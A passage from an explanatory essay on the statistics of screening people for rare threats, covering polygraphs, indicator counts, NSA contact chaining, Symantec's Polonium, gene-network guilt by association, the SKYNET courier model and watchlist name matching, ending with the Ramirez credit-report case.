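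The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and worked out the results at two thresholds, a "suspicious" one that made the test easy to fail and a "friendly" one that made it hard to fail. The last three rows of this table follow from the committee's counts.

| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Other employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
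| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | 51 |
| Spies among those who pass | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

Moving to the friendly threshold spares 1,559 loyal employees and makes someone who fails about ten times as likely to be a spy. But 39 of the 41 people who fail are still innocent, and six more spies get through. The test would classify more than 99.5% of employees correctly but would miss eight in ten spies.

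The agency also learns very little from a pass at the friendly threshold. One employee in 1,000 was a spy before the test, compared with one in 1,245 among those who pass. The committee worried that officials would trust the test too much and relax their other precautions.

These figures assume a more accurate polygraph than the evidence supports. The committee used an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar has a 90% chance of looking more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. A coin toss would score 0.50. The National Research Council reports elsewhere in the book that the median in the laboratory data was 0.86, and the committee thought that real screening would be less accurate than laboratory testing.

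A small drop in a polygraph test's accuracy index produces many more false flags. If two tests each catch half the spies, one with an index of 0.80 produces about three times as many false flags per spy caught as one with 0.90, according to *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002). The book points out that this example also assumes no spy has learned to beat the polygraph. The committee concluded that the Energy Department faced an unacceptable choice between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats.

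### Fifteen coincidences out of a thousand

Many screens count indicators and flag anyone who reaches a set total. The Alien Enemies form, with its eight points, is a small example. Pollanen analyses a much larger system that checks everyone in a city against 1,000 indicators, such as visits to particular places. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

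Fifteen matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because any 15 of the 1,000 indicators can trigger an alert. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 indicators picked in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵, but there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15. An innocent person matches five indicators on average, and some people match many more by luck. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare and independent events, gives a 0.0226% chance of 15 or more matches. In a city of one million innocent people, that produces about 226 false alerts.

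If the city also contained ten real targets and the system caught them all, its likelihood ratio would be more than 4,000. Even so, about 96% of its flags would be wrong.

Collecting more data can make this worse. If the agency doubles the number of indicators to 2,000 and leaves the threshold at 15, innocent people match ten on average, and about 83,000 per million reach the threshold. Pollanen concludes that once there is enough data, adjusting the threshold cannot prevent failure. That seems too strong, because by his formula, an agency that also doubled the threshold to 30 would get fewer than one false alert per million. However, the higher threshold wouldn't help if real targets rarely matched 30 indicators. The calculation also assumes that the indicators are independent.

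Indicators are rarely independent. Suppose that the original 1,000 come in 100 bundles of ten, and that anyone who matches one indicator in a bundle matches all ten. Innocent people still match five indicators on average, but anyone who matches two bundles now has 20 matches, which is enough to pass the threshold of 15. About 90,000 innocent people per million will be flagged this way, compared with 226 when the indicators were independent.

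Location data behave somewhat like this, because someone who often visits one street probably visits the next street too. Pollanen estimates that 10,000 squares on a city map could carry only as much independent information as 64, if visits are related over about 500 metres. He calls this a rough approximation.

The Alien Enemies form has the same weakness. A man who shares a flat with two gang members will probably appear in group photos with them, and anyone watching the building will often see him with them. The form gives two points each for the shared flat, the photos and the sightings, so he can collect six of the eight points because of who he lives with.

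### People who are watched more closely

A database contains only what somebody recorded. If police patrol one neighbourhood every night and seldom visit another, they will record more stops and suspicious contacts in the first, even if the residents of both behave the same way.

Pollanen works through an example with two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each. A system checks each person against 100 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least three. Each indicator has a 0.5% chance of matching a given person in the lightly watched neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the heavily watched one. The system flags about 1,400 people in the first and 32,300 in the second. Four times as many chance matches per person lead to about 23 times as many false flags.

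In his 2026 paper, Pollanen imagines two groups in which 3% of people will commit a violent offence, and a tool that counts ten risk markers and catches 62.4% of future offenders in both. Among people who won't offend, each marker appears in 15% of the less policed group and 35% of the more policed group. The tool wrongly flags 1.1% of the people who won't offend in the first group and 14.8% in the second. Its precision, the share of flagged people who will offend, is therefore 64% in the first group and 11% in the second.

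The example assumes that closer policing adds markers only to the records of people who will not offend. Police would presumably also record more about future offenders, which would help the tool flag them. When Pollanen allows for some of this extra recording, the gap in precision narrows only from about sixfold to fivefold.

The Broward County data fit the pattern. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors on average as white defendants, but their false-positive rate was 2.9 times as high (14.2% versus 4.9%). Pollanen does not claim that policing caused the difference, and real differences in past conduct could also contribute to it.

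The same problem affects screens that look for links. If an agency monitors one community's phone calls and ignores another's, it will find more people in contact with suspects in the first community. If officials then use those contacts as a reason to monitor that community more closely, they will find still more.

### When a mostly wrong flag is still useful

A screen with low precision can still be worth using. A doctor may sensibly use a cheap test whose positive results are usually wrong, if a better test can then show which of those patients have the disease. The first test's value depends on the second test's cost and accuracy.

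European Union rules require authorities to screen airline passenger records for possible terrorists and serious criminals. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites an estimate that screening with 99.9% accuracy would produce 500,000 false flags a year. The true accuracy is secret. An official must review each flag before passing it to the police. If a review took ten minutes, which is only a guess, about 50 full-time staff could handle all 500,000. Employing them would be worthwhile to catch even a few terrorists, provided the reviews are competent and the passengers they clear suffer no further trouble.

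Wernick and colleagues also surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and estimated that they would accept a false-positive rate of 14.7% for the sake of safe air travel. The EU estimate implies about 500 million screened passengers a year, so at that rate the system would wrongly flag more than 70 million of them. The researchers suggest that this may reflect Finns' high trust in their authorities, and they wonder whether people can properly weigh harms that fall on others.

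Following up on flags can also be prohibitively expensive. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, considers software that looks for attacks in a large computer network's traffic. If the software raised a false alarm on 0.37% of data packets, it would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour at one network's 2011 traffic level. An analyst can examine about 12 an hour, so the network's owner would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher acknowledges that checking whole sessions instead of single packets would reduce the number of alarms. Many of the alarms may also be easy to dismiss, but he says nobody has verified this.

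When no good follow-up exists, a weak flag may be useless. In *Me on COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (May 2020), the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that an alert from such an app was not accurate enough to justify two weeks of quarantine, and that people could not confirm it without cheap, fast and accurate tests. Schneier has often attacked mass surveillance on these grounds, but he also published an analysis in which the same arithmetic favours data mining for stolen credit cards. Card theft is much more common than terrorism, and a bank can check a suspicious payment by asking the customer.

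Another defence is that a screen can deter people even if it is inaccurate. The National Research Council thought polygraph tests might discourage wrongdoing and prompt confessions because people believe the machine works. This defence is weaker for association screens, because people can't change some of the links they flag, such as where someone was born. An employee who fears the polygraph can at least decide not to sell secrets. Where people can avoid a link, by leaving a group or dropping a friend, the screen will deter innocent associations as well as guilty ones.

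### Screening fewer people

An agency can raise the base rate by screening only the people in its most sensitive jobs. Suppose that eight of the ten spies are among the 1,000 employees with access to the best secrets. The base rate in that group is 0.8%, and the imaginary screen's precision rises from 1.6% to 11%. It flags about 50 innocent people instead of 500. The agency no longer screens the other two spies, but their jobs give them access to less valuable secrets.

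This works only if spies are concentrated in those jobs. If the 1,000 employees include just one of the ten spies, the base rate is still 0.1% and the precision does not change, so the agency has only done a tenth as much screening. The choice of jobs acts as a first test with its own likelihood ratio, and an AI laboratory that vets only staff with access to its most valuable models is relying on that test.

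In October 2006, four years after the scientists questioned the polygraph's accuracy, the Energy Department stopped using it as a general screen, according to Cumming's (2007) Congressional Research Service report, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. By the report's figures, the number of employees covered fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. That would have removed most of the false flags, but it improved precision only if the remaining jobs contained more than their share of spies.

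### A second test

A second test can help much more if it is independent of the first, meaning that among spies, and separately among everyone else, the result of the first test does not affect the chance of failing the second. The two likelihood ratios then multiply.

Suppose the agency gives its 508 flagged employees a second test that also catches 80% of spies and flags 5% of other people, but measures something unrelated to the first. About six spies and 25 innocent employees will fail both. The combined likelihood ratio is 16 × 16 = 256, and precision rises from 1.6% to 20%. A third test of the same kind would raise it to 80%. But each test misses a fifth of the remaining spies, so only about five of the ten would fail all three.

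The National Research Council calls this serial testing and contrasts it with parallel testing, where failing any one test is enough to be flagged. Using two of these tests in parallel would catch nearly all ten spies but also flag about 974 innocent people. Doctors often use parallel tests to rule out a disease and serial tests to confirm a diagnosis before acting on it.

A second test that reuses the first test's evidence adds nothing. Suppose the agency flags an employee because his brother works for a foreign ministry, then asks another office for its opinion, and that office reads the same file. If the office does this for all 508 flagged employees, it will flag nearly all of them again, whether or not they are spies. The second test's likelihood ratio is 1, so precision stays at 1.6%. But the employee now has two adverse reports, and a manager who thinks they are independent will take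 the evidence to be 16 times stronger than it is. The American Legion official who was asked for proof against Gypsy Rose Lee also reused the first test's evidence by citing *Red Channels* again.

Many real tests fall between these cases. If the second office flags 80% of the spies who failed the first test but also 40% of the innocent people who failed it, the likelihood ratio is 2, and precision rises only to about 3%. The Council reported that at least one US agency followed one type of polygraph test with another, somewhat different type. An honest person whose nerves made him fail the first might easily fail the second for the same reason. The committee found no serious studies of how well security agencies' tests work in combination, and knew of no more accurate test that could follow a failed polygraph.

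### When to act on a flag

Even a precise flag does not settle what an agency should do, because the two kinds of error can have very different costs. Let *M* be the harm that the agency prevents when it acts on a right flag, *F* the harm that it does when it acts on a wrong one, and *p* the precision. Acting does more good than harm, on average, if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

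Combined with the precision formula, this means the likelihood ratio must exceed *F* / *M* times the number of non-targets per target. The National Research Council gives a more general form of this rule, which is to choose the classification with the lowest expected loss from errors.

Suppose, using invented figures, that dismissing an innocent employee does $500,000 of harm and leaving a spy in place does $100 million. The agency should then act on any flag with a precision above about 0.5%. The imaginary screen's precision is 1.6%, so the rule favours dismissing all 508 flagged employees, even though about 500 of them are innocent.

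Dismissing everyone who failed the polygraph at its suspicious threshold would almost exactly break even, preventing $800 million of harm from eight spies and doing $799 million of harm to 1,598 other people. If each spy does $50 million of damage instead of $100 million, the dismissals do about twice as much harm as good. Nobody has measured these costs well enough to choose between the two figures, so officials who want a particular answer can usually find a number that produces it.

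An agency can usually investigate a flagged employee instead of dismissing them or ignoring the flag. If an investigation costs *c* and reliably separates spies from innocent employees, it beats dismissal whenever *c* < (1 − *p*) × *F*. By the same inequality, the building firms had no reason to check their cards, but *F* now includes the worker's loss. Investigating also beats ignoring the flag whenever *c* < *p* × *M*. At $20,000 each, the agency could investigate all 508 employees for about $10 million, whereas dismissing them would do about $250 million of harm to innocent people. The committee likewise advised that if agencies used polygraph screening, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate and never as grounds for action against an employee.

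Tom Clark's remark about "even one disloyal person" amounts to treating *M* as enormous. If *M* is large enough, the rule justifies dismissing even people who passed, since a few of them may be spies too. Anyone who argues from the harm of a miss therefore has to say roughly how large that harm is.

Courts often set a minimum probability instead of estimating the harm of each possible error in every case. Federal law allows a judge to detain a defendant as dangerous before trial only on "clear and convincing evidence". In a survey that Pollanen cites, federal judges put that standard at about 75% on average. A 75% threshold is appropriate if wrongly detaining someone is three times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. If 3% of defendants would commit a violent felony, a risk tool would need a likelihood ratio of 97 to meet that standard by itself, but the tools that courts use have ratios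 of about 2 to 6.

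## How suspicion passes along links between people

Knowing a spy is some evidence that a person is a spy, because spies need couriers, handlers and recruits, and often find them among people they already know. Gang members also spend much of their time with each other, so gang databases record people's companions. Researchers call this tendency of similar people to associate homophily. Where it is strong, a link to a known target can make someone hundreds of times more likely to be a target too. But an investigator who moves from a suspect to his friends, and then to their friends, soon reaches people who are hardly more suspicious than anyone else.

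### How fast a link weakens

Suppose a share π of a population are targets, and let *h* measure the resemblance between neighbours, meaning people with a direct link. With probability *h*, a person has the same status as his neighbour, target or not. Otherwise his status is a random draw from the whole population. If *h* is 0, a person's status is unrelated to his neighbour's, and if *h* is 1, the two always match. *h* might be high for an AI model and its parent, and it is surely low for two people who spoke once on the phone.

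The likeness reaches a friend's friend only if it passes along both links, which happens with probability *h*². Over *d* links the probability is *h*ᵈ. If the likeness passes all the way from a known target, the person at the far end is a target too. If it breaks anywhere, he is a target with probability π, like a stranger. Adding the two cases gives

chance that someone *d* links from a target is a target = π + (1 − π)*h*ᵈ.

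The table applies this formula to illustrative numbers. One person in 10,000 is a target, *h* is 0.05, and each person leads to 40 new contacts.

| Links from the known target | People flagged | Precision | Expected targets among them | Expected targets among as many random people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5% | 2 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 0.26% | 4 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 0.02% | 14 | 6.4 |

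A direct contact is about 500 times as likely as a stranger to be a target, while someone three links away is only about twice as likely. The third step yields more targets than the first two together, but the investigator could have found nearly half that number by picking 64,000 people at random.

Verifying contacts at each step greatly reduces the number of people checked. Suppose the investigator checks the 40 direct contacts, finds the two targets, and follows only their links. He then checks 80 people at the second step and about 160 at the third. In total, he checks 280 people instead of 65,640 and finds about 14 targets instead of about 21. Most of the targets he misses are connected to the first target only by chance, because in this model a link to an innocent contact is no reason for suspicion.

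The FBI reached Julius Rosenberg in 1950 by following links between people. After the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying, the FBI identified his courier, Harry Gold. Gold's confession led to a machinist, David Greenglass, who named his brother-in-law Rosenberg. Rosenberg was three links from Fuchs, but each step started from someone who had confessed.

The model overestimates how far three steps would reach, because real friends share friends and the number of new people would be less than 64,000. A careful conspirator may also pass messages through a shopkeeper who knows nothing about them, and an investigator who clears the shopkeeper and stops there will miss the recipient. That risk is the best reason to look two links out before checking anyone.

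### Contact chaining in American phone records

In the years after the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed which number had called which, but not what anyone said. Before analysts could search them, an NSA official had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that a particular number, the seed, was associated with terrorism. Analysts could then retrieve the seed's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. The NSA called this process contact chaining and called each step a hop.

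The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reviewed the programme after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. The board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) gives the example of a seed with 75 contacts, each of whom has 75 new ones, and so on. Two hops reach 5,625 numbers, and three reach more than 420,000.

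The NSA also kept the results. The blog post *Ancient History*, by emptywheel, quotes a passage of the board's report that describes a "corporate store" of all calls within three hops of every approved seed. Analysts could search this store for any valid foreign-intelligence purpose, using numbers that nobody suspected of anything. An official had to justify suspicion only of the seed, not of the people three hops away.

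The board recommended stopping at two hops (emptywheel, 2014). Its majority found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. Bamzai and Nitze recall in *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze* that the board split three to two on the key findings about the programme's value. A month before the board's report, a separate review group appointed by President Obama had concluded that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks" (quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank).

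These findings concern usefulness and don't give a precision, because nobody established how many people in the chains were terrorists. Defenders can argue that an empty chain is also useful because it suggests that a foreign plotter has no accomplice in the country. That is true if accomplices usually phone each other on numbers the NSA can see.

In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection. Under the USA FREEDOM Act, phone companies kept the records and a court had to approve each request, which could cover two hops. Landau and Lubin (2020) report that the NSA still collected hundreds of millions of records with 40 court orders a year. PCLOB reports 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018. It found that the 2018 records came from 14 orders based on suspicion of international terrorism and covered more than 19 million phone numbers. FCW, a government technology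 news outlet, reports that 11 people were targeted that year.

That works out at about 1.7 million phone numbers per target. If everyone had equally many contacts, each person would need about 1,300 of them to produce that total in two hops, and hardly anyone phones that many people. Some targets may have used several phones, but more likely a few numbers in the first hop had enormous numbers of contacts. The board notes that the totals include duplicates and numbers that businesses used for marketing. Two people who get the same sales call are two hops apart, but that link has no value as evidence.

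In June 2018 the NSA announced that it had deleted three years of these records because of "technical irregularities", and later decided not to ask for the programme's renewal.

### Combining several links

According to PCLOB, the NSA wanted to use contact chaining to map an attacker's network or find connections between the attacker and people it already knew about. This is a better use than flagging everyone in reach, because someone with links to two known targets is far more suspicious than someone with a link to one. With the illustrative numbers above, one direct link gives a 5% chance of being a target, and two would give about 97%, provided the links are independent evidence.

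A person's links to suspects, like the indicators on the Alien Enemies form, are often not independent of one another. A journalist who covers a terrorist group will have several members' numbers in his phone, all for the same innocent reason.

Belief propagation is a standard algorithm for combining evidence from many links at once. It works on a graph, which is a set of nodes (people, computers or files) joined by links. The algorithm has five steps.

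1. Give each node a prior, the probability that it is good or bad before the algorithm considers its links.
2. Give each link a small table showing how likely good is to be joined to good, and bad to bad.
3. For each link, compute a "message" in each direction, which is a pair of numbers for how strongly the evidence on one side supports "good" and "bad" on the other.
4. Recompute all the messages from the latest ones, and repeat until they stop changing or a set number of rounds is over.
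5. Multiply each node's prior by all its incoming messages, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives the node's final probability, or "belief".

The message from node *i* to node *j* is

*m*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ) = Σ φ(*x*ᵢ) × ψ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) × Π *m*ₖᵢ(*x*ᵢ),

where φ is the prior of *i* and ψ is the link's table. The sum runs over the two possible states of *i*, good and bad. The product runs over all the neighbours of *i* except *j*. Leaving *j* out matters, because otherwise *j*'s own evidence would come straight back to it as if it were new.

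Suppose an unknown file is on a computer that also holds a known virus. The virus has a 99% prior probability of being bad, the computer and the unknown file each have a 50% prior, and each link has a 0.7 probability of joining two good items or two bad ones. The message from the virus to the computer is then 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.696 for "bad". The message from the computer to the unknown file is 0.696 × 0.7 + 0.304 × 0.3, or about 0.58, so the file's chance of being bad rises from 50% to 58%. If the file is on three such computers, each with a different virus, the chance is 72%.

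Suspicion fades with each link, as it did in the chain of contacts. The estimated probability of being bad is 49 percentage points above 50% for the virus, 19.6 points above for the computer and 7.8 points above for the unknown file. Each link multiplies the excess by 0.4, the value of *h* in this example.

In a graph with loops, evidence can still return to its origin and be counted twice. The algorithm may then produce overconfident estimates. The messages are also not guaranteed to converge, though in practice they often do.

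### Polonium, where the links worked

The security company Symantec used this algorithm to detect malicious software (malware). Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Polonium*, describe a graph of 48 million computers and 903 million files, with 37 billion links that each connect a file to a computer it was found on. They assumed that bad files tend to appear on computers with poor reputations, and Symantec scored those reputations with a secret formula. Each file had a prior probability of being good, which was 99% if Symantec already knew the file was good and 1% if it knew the file was bad. For an unknown file, the prior depended on how many computers had it, since good files usually spread widely.

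The researchers set each link's strength extremely low, at 0.501 for like joined to like and 0.499 for unlike. They also had to change the algorithm, because when suspicion passed from files back to computers in the ordinary way, the computers' scores swung too far and distorted the files' scores in turn. They thought this happened because a file is weaker evidence about a computer than the computer's own record is. So they made the file scores one of several inputs to the reputation formula instead.

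To test the system, the researchers hid the labels of a tenth of the known files. Among files on at least four computers, Polonium caught 84.9% of the malware after one round and 87.1% after seven, while wrongly flagging 1% of the good files. The likelihood ratio after seven rounds was therefore 87. Symantec's analysts later hand-labelled a sample of files from customers' computers and found that Polonium raised the detection rate of the company's existing tools by ten percentage points, again with 1% of good files flagged. This evaluation was not independent, but Symantec's staff had used the system on real files as well as in a laboratory test.

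The system did much worse on files with few links. After the first round, it had caught 48% of the malware among files found on only two or three computers, a rate the researchers considered too low to be usable. About 850 million of the 903 million files had appeared on only one computer, and the published detection rates don't cover those.

Symantec had several advantages that agencies screening people usually lack. It had many files that experts had already labelled, so it could measure the system's errors and adjust it to reduce them. An analyst who doubts a flag can take the file apart to find out what it does. Malware was also common. Symantec had reported in 2008 that people might be releasing more malicious and unwanted programs than legitimate ones. With a likelihood ratio of 87, about 99% of flags are right if half of new files are bad, but under 1% are right if only one file in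 10,000 is bad. The company could also correct many of Polonium's false flags with its other tools, and waiting for a correction does not harm a file.

### Gene networks, where a few links did most of the work

Biologists have a method called "guilt by association". If an unfamiliar gene is linked to genes that repair DNA, for example because their proteins bind to each other, biologists infer that it may help repair DNA too. Wolfe, Kohane and Butte (2005) argued in *Systematic survey reveals general applicability of "guilt-by-association" within gene coexpression networks* that the principle holds widely. Researchers usually test the method by hiding what some genes do and checking whether an algorithm can work it out from the genes' neighbours, which it often can.

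In *"Guilt by Association" Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule*, Gillis and Pavlidis (2012) asked which links produced the good scores. They combined five networks of yeast genes, with a total of 72,481 links, and removed one link at a time to see how well the algorithm could still predict 1,746 gene functions. Most removals made little difference to any function. But for the average function, the most important link accounted for 39% of the performance, or 24% if each link's share is capped at 100%. A network of 350 links predicted functions better than the other 72,131 links.

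They also showed that a respectable score requires little information. They matched the score of a well-studied mouse network of 4.5 million links with a network of only 23, chosen to join genes with many functions in common. This shows that a network can score well overall even if millions of its links are uninformative, though the 23 links are not a summary of the real network.

An association screen that does well on past cases may still be unreliable for people with weaker links. Suppose an agency hides the names of some known spies and finds that its software can recover most of them from phone records. That success may come from a few calls within one spy ring. If so, the test provides very little evidence about how accurate the software is for a student who once phoned a suspect, although the agency will score him the same way.

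Well-connected genes caused another problem. Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, found that they could make good predictions with data that did not show which gene was linked to which. Genes with many links tend to have many known functions, so an algorithm can do well by naming the same well-connected genes every time. Gillis and Pavlidis attributed about half of the method's performance to this. *State of the interactomes*, a later comparison of gene networks, sets each network's score against a baseline that uses only the number of links each gene has. Screens of people need the same comparison, because if a list of the people with the most phone contacts would have caught as many suspects, the agency has learned nothing from who phoned whom.

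Gillis and Pavlidis found one clear exception: proteins that bind together into a complex. Nearly every member of such a complex is linked to nearly every other, so the method worked very well and no single link was critical. The human equivalent is someone in regular contact with most members of a small cell, rather than someone who has called one of them.

They accept that linked genes share functions more often than chance would predict, and they think the principle works well for biologists who study one gene at a time and can reject misleading links. They also say the fault may lie partly in the catalogue of gene functions rather than in the networks. One of their remedies was to remove half of the links, starting with those to the best-connected genes, and the predictions stayed about as good. An agency could do something similar with phone records by discarding marketing lines and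 switchboards before counting hops.

### SKYNET and the seven couriers

NSA's *SKYNET*, a 2012 presentation that Snowden leaked, describes a program for finding Al Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan. The analysts had records for about 55 million "selectors", which here means phone identities, so a person with two phones counts twice. The program looked for phones whose owners travelled and made calls the way couriers did, and the analysts deliberately ignored links to known couriers. It still flagged people, as an association screen does, without evidence that they had done anything wrong.

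The analysts had seven known courier phones. They trained the software on six of them and on 100,000 randomly chosen phones whose users they assumed to be innocent, then checked whether it could pick out the seventh. They repeated this with each courier phone left out in turn. With the threshold set to miss half of the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping mobile numbers with interesting travel patterns. The false-positive rate fell to 0.008%.

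Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) points out that a false-positive rate of 0.18% would produce about 99,000 false flags among 55 million phones. A rate of 0.008% would produce about 4,400. The lower rate implies a likelihood ratio of 6,250, which is far better than most screens achieve. Even at that rate, half of the flags would be right only if about 8,800 of the phones belonged to couriers. If 100 did, about 1% of the flags would be right.

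The rates are uncertain. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said the NSA's assessment was worthless if the agency had tested the software on the same records it used for training. The slides describe leaving out each phone before testing on it, which answers part of this objection. But the test included only seven phones, so if the software found four of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. And if two of the phones belonged to the same man, leaving out only one would have made the test too easy, because the software would still have trained on the other.

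The analysts also ran the software on all 55 million phones. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 that scored highest, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one. The analysts took this as a hopeful sign and called the results preliminary. The overlap is some evidence that the software found people who interested the NSA. However, the added training examples came from the NSA's own reports, so the software may partly have learned to pick out people the agency was already watching.

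The highest-scoring traveller between Peshawar and Lahore was probably Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, according to The Intercept (2015). He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and his work required him to travel to meet militants. A slide labels him a "member of Al-Qa'ida" and gives his terrorism watch-list number. He denied belonging to the group, and the presentation contains no evidence that he belonged to it. The watch-list number suggests that the government had suspected him before SKYNET scored him, so the analysts may have seen his high score as a success.

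Letters from bin Laden's house support Zaidan's account. In one, bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary but not to let him interview the family. In another, he worried that someone might be tracking journalists, especially Zaidan, without their knowledge. People take these precautions with an outsider. But strangers had delivered bin Laden's tapes to Zaidan, so someone looking for couriers could have learned a lot by watching him. The phone records may have been a good reason to think he met couriers, but they were no reason to call him a member.

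How the NSA used SKYNET's scores remains in dispute. Ars Technica, as reported by Nextgov, suggested that the scores could help choose targets for drone strikes. The Intercept cited an earlier remark by Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, that "we kill people based on metadata". Neither outlet had evidence that a score had led to a strike, and the NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used information about the people SKYNET identified. A second NSA presentation lists the courier models alongside other signals, such as common contacts, shared travel and frequent SIM card changes, which suggests that analysts saw more than a single score.

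Even 4,400 false flags might be tolerable if analysts use the list to decide what to read, but not if it is used to decide whom to kill. A courier's phone patterns helped the CIA find bin Laden, but the agency started with a courier it had already identified and watched the house for months before the raid.

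## Matching a person to a listed name

Even if every entry on a list is accurate, a car dealer that consults it may turn away a customer who only shares a name with someone on it. The CIA could watch the courier's house for months, but to check a match, a dealer or an airline usually has only a few seconds and whatever the customer typed into a form.

In name matching, a flag is correct if the customer is the listed person. Whether that person deserves to be listed is a separate question that auditors try to answer.

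### From a typed name to a score

Matching software usually begins by standardising the names. It puts them into capitals, removes accents, hyphens and titles, and may convert variants such as Mohamed and Muhammad to a single form. Some programs also ignore middle names and second surnames.

The software then makes a "fuzzy" comparison, which allows for small differences. A simple method counts the letters that must change to turn one name into the other. JOSE GONZALEZ and JOSE GONZALES differ in one letter out of 12, so they are 92% alike. Better systems also compare other details, such as date of birth, and combine the results into a score. Anyone who scores above a set threshold is a possible match.

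The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks air passengers with a system of this kind, called Secure Flight. TSA staff can adjust the weight of each piece of information, the threshold, and the allowed gap between two birth dates, according to *Aviation Security* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The real settings are secret, so the table below uses invented ones, with the name worth 70% of the score and the birth date 30%.

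| Traveller, compared with a listed Jose Gonzalez | Score on name alone | Score on name and birth date |
|---|---|---|
| Same spelling, same birth date | 100 | 100 |
| One letter different, same birth date | 92 | 94 |
| Same spelling, different birth date | 100 | 70 |
| One letter different, different birth date | 92 | 64 |

With a threshold of 85, a search on names alone flags all four travellers, while a search that includes birth dates flags only the first two. If the agency raises the threshold to 95, the search on names alone still flags the innocent man in the third row, because his name is a perfect match, but clears the man in the second row, who may well be the listed Gonzalez with a typing error in his booking. A stricter threshold can't clear someone with exactly the same name as a listed person, so the agency needs a second piece of information, such as a birth date.

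Agencies often set their software to return many possible matches so that a misspelling doesn't let a listed person through. In 2007, GAO reported that people on the watchlist had boarded aircraft or entered the country, and that agencies were trying to improve their matching software and the data on the list.

### How chance matches multiply

Let *N* be the number of unlisted people who go through a screen, *L* the number of entries on the list, and *f* the average probability that one of those people matches a given entry. Then

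expected chance matches = *N* × *L* × *f*.

This counts matches rather than people, so someone who matches two entries counts twice. The next table uses invented figures. The last two columns assume that birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years and are unrelated to names.

| Entries | People screened | Share of people who match an average entry | Chance matches on name | Also born within a year of the listed date | Also born on the listed date |
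|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 40 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 400 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 100,000 | 4,000 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 40,000 | 55 |

Suppose that 100 of the 10 million people in the third row are listed and that the software matches them all. Precision is then 0.1% on name alone, 2.4% with birth dates a year or less apart, and about 95% with identical birth dates. But if the list has the wrong birth date for 20 of the 100, a search for identical dates will miss those 20. This is why agencies accept a range of dates, even though it produces more wrong matches.

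A few common names can produce most of the errors. Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, said that thousands or even tens of thousands of people may share a name, according to My Compliance Resource's *CFPB Critical of Credit Bureau Procedures*. If 10,000 other people share a listed name, that one entry can cause as many wrong matches as 10,000 entries whose names each belong to one other person. Even a matching birth date may not show that someone is the listed person. If the 10,000 people's birth dates are spread over 50 years, there is about a 42% chance that at least one of them shares the listed person's birth date.

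Common names also make people in some ethnic groups more likely to be wrongly matched. Census data show less variety in surnames among Hispanic, Asian and Black Americans, and the CFPB warned that matching by name alone may therefore be less accurate for them, as the law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) noted. These errors can affect people who have no record at all, unlike the extra errors that come from closer policing.

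### Sergio Ramirez and the Treasury list

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez agreed on terms for a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealer asked TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit bureaus, for a joint credit report on him and his wife. The first page had an alert that his name matched one in the database of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that keeps a national security list of people American businesses may not deal with. The salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell him the car because he was on "a terrorist list".

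The credit report also gave details of the two listed men he supposedly matched, according to the appeals court's account, which TransUnion (2020) included in its Supreme Court filing. Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre was born in November 1951. Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera was born on 14 January in the 1960s, with the last digit of the year missing. The customer, Sergio L. Ramirez, was born in 1976. Comparing birth dates would have ruled out both men, even with the missing digit.

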